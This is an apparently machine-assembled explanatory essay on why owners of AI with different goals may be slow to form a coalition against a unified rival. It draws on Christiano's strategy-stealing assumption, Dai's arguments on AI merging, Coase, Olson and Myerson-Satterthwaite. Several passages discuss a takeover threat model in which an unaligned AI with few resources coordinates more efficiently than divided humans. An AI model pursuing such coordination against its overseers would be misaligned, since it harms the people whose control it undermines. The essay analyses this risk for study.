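# Bargaining Delay and Holdouts When Owners of AI with Different Goals Try to Form a Coalition

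## Why owners with different goals might agree too slowly

Bargaining delay is the time between when an agreement would benefit all parties and when it binds them. Economists and political scientists have studied it for decades, mostly in disputes over money, territory and natural resources. Writers on artificial intelligence took up the subject because they worried that a rival with a single goal could gain from the delay. One AI system, or one person who commands many, can start pursuing a goal immediately, but owners of AI who want different things must first agree on what their joint effort is for, and a rival whose resources compound keeps growing while they talk.

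Here, a principal is the person or organisation an AI system acts for. Principals form a coalition when an agreement binds them to pool resources or act jointly. A unified bloc is a set of AI owners or AI systems that pursue the same goal and so do not need such an agreement.

### What alignment leaves open

Owners with different goals might agree too slowly even if every AI system were faithful to its owner. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI system aligned with an operator if the system is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. This definition concerns the system's motive, not its competence, and Christiano adds that alignment in this sense is "not the problem of figuring out which thing is right". Two owners who want different things would therefore disagree just as much if each had a perfectly aligned system.

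Aligning every system with human values in general would not remove the difficulty. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that each additional principal shrinks the set of preferences that all of them share, until the set is effectively empty. The shared values that remain, such as justice, fairness and welfare, are too abstract to give a machine an objective. Stefan Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) that bargaining between several powerful systems could fail catastrophically, and that aligning each one does not sufficiently address that risk.

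People who want different final outcomes can still gain by dealing with each other. In *Moral Trade*, a paper in moral philosophy, Victoria cares most about animal welfare and gives about $100 a year to poverty charities. She makes a deal with a man who cares about poverty but not about animals. He gives up meat, and several hundred dollars a year of her money go to fighting poverty. Neither would have made the sacrifice alone, and both are pleased with the result. The surplus of an agreement is the total the parties gain by making it rather than not. Here the surplus is real but hard to measure, since she counts it in animals and he counts it in poverty relief, and there is no obvious halfway point. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* treats trade or compromise between people who agree only partly about ethics as the most likely route to a future close to the best one.

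Transaction costs, the costs of finding partners, negotiating, and writing and enforcing an agreement, reduce the surplus. Wei Dai's mailing-list post *trade or merge?* (2008) compares two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and contract enforcement, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, the costs of getting people who work for you to serve your ends rather than their own. Dai suspected that merging would be far more attractive for two AI systems than for two companies.

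### Ninety-nine groups against one

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) asks whether humans who control 99% of the world's resources, with unaligned AI controlling the other 1%, can expect to end up with at least 99% of the long-run future. The hopeful answer rests on the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if the humans can decide later what to do with it, which matters because they do not yet know what they want. "Stealing" is a term from game theory and involves no spying. The humans' own AI searches for good plans in the same way as the rival's AI, but the humans get the gains.

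Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* considers games in which each of *n* players picks an action and receives a nonnegative share of a total of 1. The games are symmetric, so swapping two players' actions swaps their shares. Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total in expectation, whatever the unknown facts about the environment turn out to be. Suppose *k* = 100 and a coalition of 99% of the players faces a rival group with the other 1%. The coalition can divide itself into 99 groups, each as large as the rival, and each group can independently draw its members' actions from the probability distribution that the rival uses. By symmetry, all hundred groups then have the same expected share, so the rival gets no more than a hundredth of the total in expectation.

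The argument depends on two conditions. First, the majority must know the rival's strategy in a form it can copy. Taylor called this a major problem because the best way to gather resources depends on one's position. Second, and this is easier to overlook, the members of each of the 99 groups must work together as well as the rival's members do.

A game that Taylor used for a companion theorem shows how much players can lose by failing to coordinate. Every player names a number up to a million, and the players who named the most popular number divide the whole prize equally, with ties going to the lower number. Suppose there are 1,000 players, ten of whom form a bloc that picks one number at random and names it together. If the other 990 form 99 groups of ten that do the same, the bloc's expected share is 1% of the prize. If the 990 each pick a number at random on their own, hardly any number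 is named by even two of them, and the bloc wins almost all of the prize. The 990 could avoid this with a simple convention, such as everyone naming the number 1, because no player cares which number wins. Owners with different goals do care which goal their group adopts, so they have to bargain instead of relying on a simple convention.

### The ninth failure and Christiano's answers

Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He thought failure to align AI was the most important, and he treated threats by a minority as a separate item. He called the ninth "short-term unity and coordination" and credited it to Dai. Some actors have long-term values that are easy to state, represent formally and reason about. AI systems may be especially likely to have such values. These actors can write down an explicit compromise between their values and pursue it. Humans who do not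 yet know what they want cannot do this, so they must find a way to govern whatever their joint venture produces. AIs with 1% of resources might therefore form a single, very efficient coalition while humans fail to form 99 equally efficient ones.

He did not expect this to be a big problem, for a reason that has two parts. The damage can be no larger than the efficiency that a big coalition gains over smaller ones, and good governance among the humans shrinks it further. He then listed arrangements that he thought already good enough for people who want flexible influence:

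- Participants can hold a lottery that concentrates their influence in one winner. They can also gather resources now for a lottery later, which gives them time to grow wiser and to strike bargains about the future before anyone knows who has won.
- They can divide what the coalition produces equitably, and negotiate afterwards about what to do with it.
- They can add votes that overrule certain uses of the resources, delegate different kinds of authority to different systems, or rely on parties whom everyone trusts.

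These proposals all have people act together now and argue about their goals later. This can work because people with different goals can still agree that they all want resources. It is a good answer, probably the best available, and it means the early bargain is over shares of a common pool of resources rather than what the future should look like.

Owners who agree to share "equitably" or to hold a lottery must still bargain over the terms. They have to decide what "equitably" means when one member contributes computing power and another contributes land or votes. A lottery needs agreed odds and a way to make the losers comply, and a person who mainly wants to keep some minimum for herself may refuse a one-in-99 chance of everything. Christiano noted that many of these procedures work much better among people who have similar preferences, or who trust one another not to extract concessions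 by threatening something terrible. Owners who want different final outcomes are the least likely to meet that condition.

He also expected groups with diverse preferences to reach efficient outcomes eventually, since otherwise there would be some change that every member prefers, though he called this "not obvious, especially in light of bargaining failures". Dai replied in the comments on the essay that this implied coordination is easy, at least in the long run. He pointed to the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard, and said his own uncertainty covered both ends of the range. The two positions are closer than they look, because a group can eventually reach an efficient outcome but take ten years to do so.

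As a further reason for calm, Christiano wrote that a large coalition of humans does not in practice need to copy a minority's strategy, because a majority can simply stop the minority from doing something bad. This is true if the majority already acts together. Rohin Shah, summarising the essay for his newsletter on alignment research, agreed on the same condition. He wrote that humans who had solved alignment and held 99% of resources would probably keep their share if they were not fighting among themselves.

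### Copies that do not need to bargain

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, gave a reason to expect the unified side to be efficient as well as quick. Larger companies spread fixed costs over more output and benefit from network effects, and monopolies in different industries that merge can charge each other efficient prices. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, which limits how large firms grow. Dai argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work) would largely remove this limit. If every worker in a company is a copy of one system loyal to the chief executive, the company avoids nearly all the costs that come from differences in values, such as monitoring, office politics, concealed information and staff pursuing their own careers.

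Dai's example was a monopolist who would like to charge each customer a penny less than the product is worth to that customer. Customers will not reveal what it is worth to them, so the monopolist sets one price and some worthwhile sales never happen. Copies of one AI share the same values, so one copy can ask another and expect an honest answer. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not run an entire economy, and thought it plausible that some countries would nationalise their productive resources and put them under a single AGI controlled by a leader or a small group. The unified bloc could therefore be a state whose AI systems all obey perfectly, rather than a rogue AI.

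Separate owners might hope that their AI systems could take the same shortcut by merging. Dai's earlier post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, suggested that AIs might merge into one agent by combining their utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes that guide their choices. But he wrote that an AI that lets its owner shut it down or change how it works seemingly cannot merge with one that doesn't, or with one that gives someone else this control. If he is right, the feature that keeps an AI faithful to its owner also prevents it from joining forces in the fastest way, and the owners must still trade, with all the drawbacks that brings.

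In the comments on Dai's 2019 post, Shah questioned the economic argument. At the large companies where he had worked, he said, the trouble was usually that the firm's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily, and seldom that his aims differed from the firm's. Perfectly loyal agents might have the same difficulty communicating. He added that laws already stop companies from growing too powerful. Dai answered that a firm could let its divisions run themselves and intervene only where coordination is worthwhile, and Shah came to think that conflicts of interest cause considerably greater losses than the other frictions. Dai remained somewhat doubtful, because Hanson had told him that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate quite poorly. Dai also recalled that many intellectuals had once expected, on theoretical grounds, that central planning would outperform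 markets.

Recent work also questions whether copies of an AI share one goal. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of liability for AI agents, points out that a copy of a model with a different initial prompt might have very different goals. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the point to AI systems that delegate to other AI systems, where the subordinate may develop its own goals and know things its superior does not. A bloc of copies is therefore unified only to the extent that someone keeps its goals aligned, and its speed advantage shrinks as more copies need monitoring.

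### No agreement, late agreement, partial agreement

Discussions of failed coordination often don't distinguish between outcomes that do different kinds of damage. If principals never agree, they lose the whole surplus, and they may lose more if they fight. Torges was concerned with this case. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* imagined states in an arms race, each with an AGI diplomat loyally doing its job, and asked whether the states with weaker diplomats might refuse any complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would disempower them later.

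A late agreement is harder to recognise as a failure than no agreement, because its final terms may be excellent. Even if their opponent is not growing, the parties lose roughly a year of the surplus for each year of delay. If the opponent grows faster than they do while they remain apart, the delay can defeat the purpose of the agreement. How soon that happens depends on the growth gap, which is the difference between the two growth rates.

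Some of the parties could also sign an agreement without the rest. On Christiano's figures, humans hold 99 points and the unaligned AI holds 1, so principals with 40 points outweigh the AI forty to one and can match it or stop it without waiting for unanimity. It is less clear whether they would protect anyone else. If the remaining 59 points belong to people who cannot organise, those people's shares erode, and the signatories may gain from the erosion as much as the AI does. A partial agreement is also no use for a project that needs everybody's consent, where one party can become a holdout, withholding consent to get better terms.

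There is almost no direct evidence on how long such bargains would take, so most of what is known comes from similar cases. Economists have proposed reasons why parties who would all gain from a deal may still wait, and experimenters have watched small groups divide money in the laboratory. Delays lasted months or years in bargaining over oil fields, government debts and land purchases, and some treaties and alliances were negotiated while a rival was growing. There is also some early evidence from AI developers and governments, and from experiments in which AI agents negotiate with one another. Growth models can be used to estimate the share of resources lost to a delay. Most of the bargainers in this evidence were dividing something that all of them wanted, so their behaviour is more relevant to Christiano's early bargain over flexible resources than to the argument about goals that he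 hoped to postpone.

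## Coase's theorem, unstable coalitions and free riding

Economists have a standard argument that people who would all gain from an agreement will make one, because somebody can propose terms that leave everyone better off and nobody has a motive to refuse them. Ronald Coase gave the best-known version in 1960, and economists have disagreed ever since about when it holds. Bargains can fail because the parties do not know what an agreement is worth to one another, but they can also fail when everyone knows everyone else's preferences. AI systems that made people's preferences easy to discover would not prevent failures of the second kind.

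### A farmer and a cattle-raiser

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagined a farmer and a cattle-raiser on neighbouring land with no fence between them. The cattle stray and destroy crops that sell for $1 a ton. Two steers destroy three tons a year and three steers destroy six, so the third steer does $3 of extra damage a year.

If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he pays the farmer $3 for the damage the third steer does, and he keeps the steer only if the extra meat is worth more than this payment plus his other costs. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 a year to cut the herd from three steers to two, and he gives up that money if he keeps the third. The third steer costs him $3 under either law, so he keeps the same number of cattle, and the law affects only who pays whom.

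George Stigler named this result the "Coase theorem" in a 1966 textbook. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) found dozens of different statements of it in the literature, many inconsistent with one another, and no generally accepted proof. His own version is that rational people who can transact at no cost will allocate resources efficiently, however the law distributes rights at the start. An allocation is efficient if no change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The stronger claim, that the allocation will be the same whoever starts with the rights, also requires, roughly, that an extra dollar matters equally to everyone and that nobody is too poor to pay what a thing is worth to them.

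The argument therefore rests on these conditions:

- Everyone knows who holds which rights at the start. Coase pointed out that without this there is nothing to trade.
- Bargaining costs nothing, and the parties have no private information about what the deal is worth to them.
- Somebody enforces what the parties agree.
- Everyone whom the outcome affects takes part in the bargain.
- The parties have something that they all value, usually money, with which to compensate whoever gives way.

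Even if all of these hold, Coase's argument concerns where the parties end up, and he said little about how long they take to get there. In another of his cases, the farmer earns $2 a year from a piece of land on which the cattle would do $3 of damage, and the cattle-raiser is liable. Any payment between $2 and $3 for leaving the land unplanted makes both men better off. The $1 difference is the surplus, and Coase wrote of a similar case that the payment would depend on how shrewdly the two men bargained. He also noticed that the cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd just to extract a bigger payment, or the farmer might plant land that he meant to abandon. He set such manoeuvres aside as "preliminaries to an agreement" that do not affect the long-run result. For owners who face a rival with compounding resources, these preliminaries matter most, because the rival grows while they bargain.

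Coase would probably not have objected. According to Medema, he considered costless bargaining a useful fiction and spent about two-thirds of the article on a world where coordination is costly.

### Three parties and no stable division

If two parties disagree about how to divide the gains, the worst they can do is walk away from each other. With three parties, any two can also leave the third out. Suppose that one owner alone earns nothing, any two together earn 8, and all three together earn 10. It is efficient for all three to join. But if they split the 10 equally, each gets 3.33, and any two of them have 6.67 between them, so two of them leave to earn 8 together.

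No other division works either. To keep every pair from leaving, each of the three pairs must receive at least 8. Adding up the pairs gives at least 24 and counts each owner twice, so the three owners would need at least 12 in total, but they have only 10. Pairs are unstable too. If two owners take 4 each, the one left out can offer one of them 5 and keep 3. The core is the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on for itself, and here it is empty.

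Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen argued in 1981 that Coase's theorem can fail when the core is empty, meaning that no division of the earnings is stable. In their example two factories, A and B, pollute a laundry, C, and are not liable for the harm. Operating separately, A earns $3,000, B $8,000 and C $24,000. By making agreements in pairs, A and B can earn $15,000 together, A and C $31,000, and B and C $36,000. Total earnings are highest if both factories close, because the laundry alone would then earn $40,000 and could pay them for closing. But the pairs' earnings add up to $82,000, and each firm belongs to two pairs, so a division that no pair would reject needs half of that, $41,000, which is $1,000 more than the firms can earn. If the factories are liable for the damage, the firms reach the best outcome. The initial rights therefore affect efficiency even though bargaining is free,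 which contradicts the theorem.

Aivazian and Callen expected "endless recontracting". In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, Coase accepted their arithmetic but not their conclusion. He worked through six rounds of the cycle, with each new pair splitting its gain equally, and found that the firms' average earnings settled down even though no single agreement lasted. He then compared those averages with a three-way deal that Aivazian and Callen had used as an illustration.

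| Profits per period | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm operates alone | $3,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 | $35,000 |
| Endless recontracting in pairs | $4,333 | $9,333 | $25,333 | $39,000 |
| C pays A and B to close | $4,750 | $9,750 | $25,500 | $40,000 |

All three firms do better with the three-way deal than with the cycle, so Coase thought they would choose it and then protect it. He wrote that contracts anyone can abandon at will are peculiar, and that real ones carry penalties. If A and B each owed C $10,000 a period for reopening the agreement, and C owed $20,000 a period to any firm it left out of a new pair, nobody would gain by breaking it.

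This argument is convincing about what happens after the firms sign, but less so about what happens before, when no penalty binds anyone and each pair can still threaten to form its own coalition. Negotiation costs do not solve this problem. Aivazian and Callen later assumed that the cost of forming a coalition rises faster than its membership, and showed that such costs can leave the core empty when it otherwise would not be. Expensive talks may end the cycling sooner, but possibly with only two firms in the coalition.

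Some groups of three or more avoid this difficulty. If the members are all alike, a full coalition has a stable division exactly when no smaller group earns more per head. In the example above, a pair earns 4 per head and the full group earns 3.33, so no division is stable. If AI removes the limits on how large an organisation can efficiently grow, as Dai argued, a bigger coalition earns more per head, and nobody gains by leaving to form a smaller one.

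The danger is greatest when part of the group can take the whole prize. Suppose 99 owners can share a prize of 990, but any 60 of them could secure it without the rest. An equal split gives each owner 10 if all 99 share the prize and 16.5 if only 60 do. A great many groups of 60 are possible, and an owner left out of one can offer to replace a member for a smaller share. Each such offer gives the members a reason to delay signing in case better terms turn up.

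### Promises that nobody can enforce

Coase's penalty clauses assume a court that can enforce them. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Daron Acemoglu argued that groups competing for political power generally cannot bargain their way to efficient policies as the farmer and the cattle-raiser do. The state enforces contracts, and no higher authority can enforce them against those who control the state. Whoever holds power therefore cannot credibly promise not to use it later.

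This can block a deal even between parties who know everything about each other. Suppose a ruler takes 20 a year from an economy that produces 50, leaving the citizens 30. A reform would raise production to 100 but remove him from power. The citizens could pay him 30 a year to allow it and still keep 70, so everyone would gain. But once he has stepped down he cannot make them pay, and they would save 30 a year by stopping. Alternatively, he could keep his power and allow the reform in return for a promise of moderate taxes. But nothing would prevent him from raising taxes once people had invested, and people who expect this will not invest. So the gains are not realized, even though both sides know about them.

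A joint AI project could put its members in the same position. An owner who hands over her computing power gives up her bargaining power, and her share of the results then depends on whoever runs the project. If the members expect to need one another again, concern for their reputations may lead them to keep their promises. That concern is weakest when control of the project could make one member so strong that it never needs the others again, which is the case that worries people most.

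Members who cannot rely on a court can still reduce the risk of being cheated by exchanging in stages. If each member contributes a tenth of its resources at a time, and stops when another fails to match it, a cheat can gain only about a tenth of what the others own. But this takes ten rounds instead of one, with time in each round to check that everybody has contributed. So a commitment problem can delay an agreement even when it does not prevent one.

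### Why a larger group may do less

A court that enforces every contract is no use if people decline to sign. Stopping a dangerous rival would benefit every owner, including those who did nothing to help. Economists call such a benefit a public good, because one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from enjoying it. People are tempted to free ride on public goods, enjoying them without helping to provide them.

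Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gave the condition under which a group will still provide some of such a good without any organisation: at least one member's own share of the benefit must exceed the cost. If a project costs 20 and brings four members equal benefits totalling 100, each gets 25 and would rather pay the entire 20 than go without. If ten members share the same total equally, each gets 10 and nobody will pay 20 alone, although the group as a whole would gain 80. With equal shares, a member's benefit from this project exceeds its cost only if the group has fewer than five members.

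Even the group of four may be slow, because each member would most like one of the other three to pay. But a small group at least has a member who will eventually pay if nobody else does.

Olson described two ways larger groups can overcome free riding. The first is selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether a person contributes. A farmers' association can sell cheap insurance only to its members, and a union can make membership a condition of employment. In the ten-member group, each person's share of the cost is 2, so a private benefit that is cheap to provide and worth a little more than 2 to each member would be enough to bring everyone in. The second is to have one member who gains enough to pay the whole cost. If one of the ten receives 30 of the 100, that member will pay the 20 alone. The other nine then pay nothing, which Olson described as the small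 exploiting the great. A coalition of AI owners with one dominant company or state might form quickly for this reason, though the dominant member would probably want terms that reflect its larger contribution.

Olson's claim that larger groups do worse does not always hold. Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), found that when groups compete for a prize, larger groups are more likely to win, however private the prize, if each person's cost of effort rises at least as steeply as the square of the effort. This is because a larger group can divide the effort among more people. If the cost of effort is its square, one person supplying 100 units bears a cost of 10,000, while ten people supplying 10 units each bear a total of 1,000. If costs rise less steeply, the larger group still has the advantage when the prize is sufficiently public.

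How reassuring this is for AI owners depends on what they contribute. Personal effort, such as campaigning or volunteering, becomes harder the more of it one person does. A computing centre twice as large costs about twice as much, which is closer to the case in which Olson's claim still holds. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies groups whose members have private information and that need some fraction of members to take part. As the group grows very large, the chance of success under the best possible organisation goes to either one or zero, depending on how fast the required fraction falls. A large coalition that can succeed with a small and shrinking share of active members is in a much better position than one that needs nearly everybody.

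### Staying away from the table

A defender of Coase can answer Olson that ten people who could gain 80 between them should sign a contract under which each pays 2. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that a truly voluntary contract also leaves people free not to negotiate. They therefore split the process into two stages. Each person first decides independently whether to take part, and then those who do take part bargain as Coase described.

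In Olson's example, if all ten members sign, each pays 2 and has a net gain of 8. A member who stays out gains 10 without paying, because the other nine still gain from going ahead at 2.22 each. The others can reason the same way and leave one by one until three are left. Each of the three pays 6.67 and has a net gain of 3.33. If one of them left, the other two would only break even, and we can assume they would not go ahead. The member who left would then lose the 3.33, so none of the three has a reason to leave.

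So the project goes ahead if three particular members know that it depends on them. But the ten are alike, and nobody wants to be one of the three. A member gains 3.33 by joining when exactly two others join, because the project then depends on that member. When three or more others join, the project would go ahead anyway, and joining only means paying a share of between 2 and 5. Joining is worthwhile only if the expected gain in the first case is at least as large as the expected payment in the second. If members decide independently, the two are equal when each joins with a probability of about 18%. At least three of the ten then join only about 26% of the time, and the group gains on average about 21 of a possible 80.

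A small cost of attending makes this worse. If coming to the meeting costs each member 0.4, or 4% of what the project is worth to that member, no probability of joining makes members indifferent between attending and staying home. Members who all reason alike then stay home. Three members chosen beforehand would still attend, but the ten would have to agree on which three.

In Dixit and Olson's model, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient outcome. They outline a form of coercion that restores efficiency. *Confining the Coase Theorem*, by Paltseva and Ellingsen, reaches a related result with a model of contract negotiation. With two players, the outcome is always efficient, even if they may refuse to negotiate. When there are more than two players and they may refuse, in some situations every outcome the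 model predicts is inefficient.

Hong and Lim (2016) ran the two-stage game as an experiment in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*. Their groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, particularly when there were more players.

The ten could sign a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign. Nobody would then gain by free riding, because a refusal would cancel the project. But the other nine might not really abandon a gain of 70 because of one refusal. If they would go ahead anyway, the refuser gets the benefit free. If they would abandon the project, each member has a veto and can become a holdout. Models in which the parties reopen any contract that leaves somebody out give more favorable results. If talks seldom break off, there is an outcome in which everyone joins at once, and in a broad class of outcomes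 everyone joins after a finite number of rounds, though that number can be large.

Free riding is also a much smaller problem when the coalition can shut out those who do not contribute. A joint project can deny outsiders its computing power or its best models, but not the benefit of stopping the rival. This favours Christiano's suggestion that people pool resources first and argue about goals later, since the others can withhold a member's share of a common pool. It also means that defence against the rival is the part of a coalition's work most likely to be underfunded. The amount of defence can vary, and the owners who join will buy only as much as suits them, without counting its benefit to those who stayed out.

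### When different values help

So far the parties have wanted shares of the same thing. If they care about different things, each can give up what matters less to it, as in the deal between Victoria and the man who gave up meat. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) gives a numerical example of a larger conflict. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to remove the suffering in them even if that means losing most habitats. Each side has an even chance of winning control of the future. Winning is worth 100 and losing 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each side.

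But the ecologists may care more about the variety of species than the number of insects. The welfarists could then remove the 60% of suffering animals that the ecologists value least, while keeping some of every species. If each side thinks this is about 60% as good as victory, each gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50 from fighting. Two evenly matched sides dividing money could get at most 50 each from a settlement, plus whatever they saved by not fighting, so the extra 10 here exists only because the two sides have different priorities.

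Differences of this kind do not always help. Tomasik considers an agent for whom the value of resources rises with their square. To such an agent, half of the resources are worth a quarter as much as all of them, while an even chance of getting them all is worth half as much, so it would rather fight than split them evenly. He thinks agents like this are rare. Sacred values are a more familiar obstacle. Offering people money to give up something they hold sacred can make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept a concession on something the other side holds sacred. This is a problem for Coase's argument, in which money can compensate anyone for anything.

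Tomasik also gives a reason to wait. The terms of a compromise depend on how likely each side is to win, so a movement that expects to grow should not settle early for too little. He makes this argument about his own cause, reducing wild-animal suffering. If both sides foresee the growth, they could in principle write it into the terms today. But they would then need a way to hold each other to those terms once their chances of winning had changed, which is the commitment problem again.

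Values may also diverge as people become able to do more. Forethought observed in *Convergence and Compromise* that people who value pleasure and people who value satisfying preferences both want better health today. With far more advanced technology, the first group might aim for an undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Owners who pool resources now and postpone bargaining over final outcomes may therefore disagree more by the time they bargain.

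Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) examines a different kind of gain, which comes from values that the parties share weakly. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as the reduction of poverty in distant countries. In the main example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill either with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. Acting alone, each chooses simulations. If all of them switch, each gets a million galaxies worth a thousandth as much apiece, which is a thousandfold improvement by their own standards.

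Trades between two parties with separate goals cannot produce a gain nearly this large. Even if two people found a way to fill both galaxies with something nearly ideal by both their standards, each would only double what they had. The large gain requires many people, and in the example the switch is worthwhile only if more than a thousand join.

Free riding is also worst in large groups. Suppose each person values a galaxy of the shared good at 1 and a galaxy of her own simulations at 1,000. If all one million people switch, each has 1,000,000. A single person who keeps her simulations while the others switch has 1,000,999. By the reasoning that reduced Olson's ten members to three, people have a reason to leave until 1,001 remain. Those who remain each have 1,001, barely more than the 1,000 they would have had alone. Free riding can therefore destroy nearly all the gain, even though the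 first person to leave gains only 999, less than a tenth of a percent of what she would have had by staying. Real people might well ignore so small a gain, and a modest penalty would remove the temptation if anyone had the authority to impose one.

Forethought initially hoped that superintelligent AI would let people fund shared goods by voluntary contract, since it could lower transaction costs and make promises more credible. It came to think that the free-rider problem is surprisingly hard to escape even then. Advanced technology might add new ways to avoid paying, such as altering oneself to stop valuing the shared good. Forethought also discusses cooperation without bargaining, in which people cooperate because their own choice is evidence about what similar minds elsewhere in a very large universe will choose. This works only for people who accept the unusual decision theory behind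 it.

The conclusion also depends on people's preferences. Some people spend a fixed fraction of their resources on each kind of good whatever its price, so they would not spend more on the shared good if cooperation made it cheaper.

Forethought's preferred arrangement for now is to spread power widely and keep a government that can tax people for shared goods they vote for. Taxation works because the government does not need each taxpayer's consent. AI owners in different countries have no common government with that power, and creating one would itself require an agreement that each country could refuse.

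## Private information and the limits of any bargaining procedure

Owners bargaining over a joint project usually know what it is worth to them but can only guess what it is worth to the others. An owner who would settle for a tenth of the gains has a reason to claim she needs half, and the others cannot tell whether she is bluffing. Economists have proved that this private information limits how well people can bargain under any rules, however many rounds of talks they hold.

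### Four requirements that conflict

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only how likely the various possible values are for the other. A good bargaining procedure would meet four requirements:

- The object changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, and only then.
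- Neither party, knowing their own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- Each party does best by reporting their value truthfully, if the other does so too.
- No outsider has to put in money.

Myerson and Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for a good. They proved that no bargaining procedure can meet all four of these conditions: the two trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does, each does best by reporting their value honestly if the other does, neither expects to lose by taking part, and the procedure needs no outside subsidy. The result holds if the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value within each range is possible.

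A proof about procedures in which both parties tell the truth also covers bargaining in which they bluff. Suppose a mediator asks both parties for their true values, works out how each would have bluffed in some bargaining game, and plays the game for them. Neither has a reason to lie, because the mediator already bluffs for them as well as they could themselves. Every game with bluffing therefore has a truthful equivalent with the same results.

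To see why the requirements conflict, suppose the object is worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. The seller will exaggerate her value if this raises the price she gets. One way to remove this temptation is to pay her the buyer's value of 60, so that her report affects only whether the sale happens. For the same reason, the buyer should pay only the seller's value of 40. Each party then gains 20, for a total of 40, but the deal creates only 20, so somebody has to supply the other 20.

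The mediator cannot recover the money through an entry fee if both values come from the same range. A seller at the top of that range will almost never sell, so she expects to gain nothing and would refuse to pay any fee. The mediator cannot charge other sellers more because he cannot tell the sellers apart. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) uses this accounting to prove the theorem. Any other truthful and efficient procedure gives the parties the same expected gains, apart from a fixed fee or bonus, so it has the same shortfall.

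As Dai argued, copies of one AI that share a goal avoid the problem. Two separate owners can also avoid it if both know that a deal is worthwhile. If the object is certainly worth less than 50 to the seller and more than 50 to the buyer, they can trade at 50 without revealing anything. A rival that threatened to take nearly everything from both owners might put them in this position. The theorem would then not apply, although each owner could still hold out for a better price than 50.

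Two parties can fail to make a deal they know is worthwhile if one has a secret that affects what the deal is worth to the other. Suppose a laboratory's unpublished technology is worth between 0 and 100 to the laboratory, with every value equally likely, and one and a half times as much to a partner. If the partner offers 60, the laboratory accepts only when the technology is worth less than 60 to it. The technology is then worth 30 on average to the laboratory and 45 to the partner, who has paid 60. The partner would also lose on average at any other price above zero. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 with the example of used cars. According to Ausubel and colleagues, no procedure can produce a trade in the laboratory example if the technology is worth less than twice as much to the partner as to the laboratory. Owners who want to pool secret AI models could face the same difficulty.

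### How much the best procedure loses

Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the case in which each party's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the parties knew each other's values, they would trade half the time and gain a combined 1/3 on average when they did, for an expected gain of 1/6.

The best procedure under private information lets the buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Giving up the less valuable deals makes exaggeration riskier, since a seller who asks for too much loses the sale more often. The parties trade in 9/32 of cases and gain 1/2 on average per trade. Their expected gain is 9/64, about 84% of the 1/6 they would expect if every worthwhile deal went through. The procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the gains, because each missed deal would have gained the parties less than 1/4.

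A simple game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied reaches this limit. The buyer and seller each write down a price. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they do not trade. In the best equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of her value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of his value plus 1/12. If the object is worth 0.4 to her and 0.6 to him, she asks for about 0.52 and he offers about 0.48, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 0.2 in total.

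A fixed price is even simpler. If the parties may trade only at a price of 1/2, they trade when the seller's value is below 1/2 and the buyer's is above it. This happens a quarter of the time with an average gain of 1/2, so they capture 1/8, or 75% of the possible gains. With other distributions of values, a fixed price can do worse. McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a well-chosen fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's. Standard terms that nobody may negotiate therefore lose some of the gains, but they take no time.

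### From missed deals to late deals

Bargaining over more rounds does not get around the theorem, as Ausubel and colleagues explain. Suppose both parties discount the future at the same rate *r*, so that an agreement reached after *t* years is worth e^(−*rt*) times what it would be worth today. An agreement that happens immediately with probability e^(−*rt*), and otherwise never, has the same expected value. So every procedure that takes time has an instant counterpart that replaces each delay with a lower probability of agreement and gives both parties the same expected results. If the slow procedure were truthful, voluntary and fully efficient without a subsidy, its instant counterpart would be too, and the theorem rules that out.

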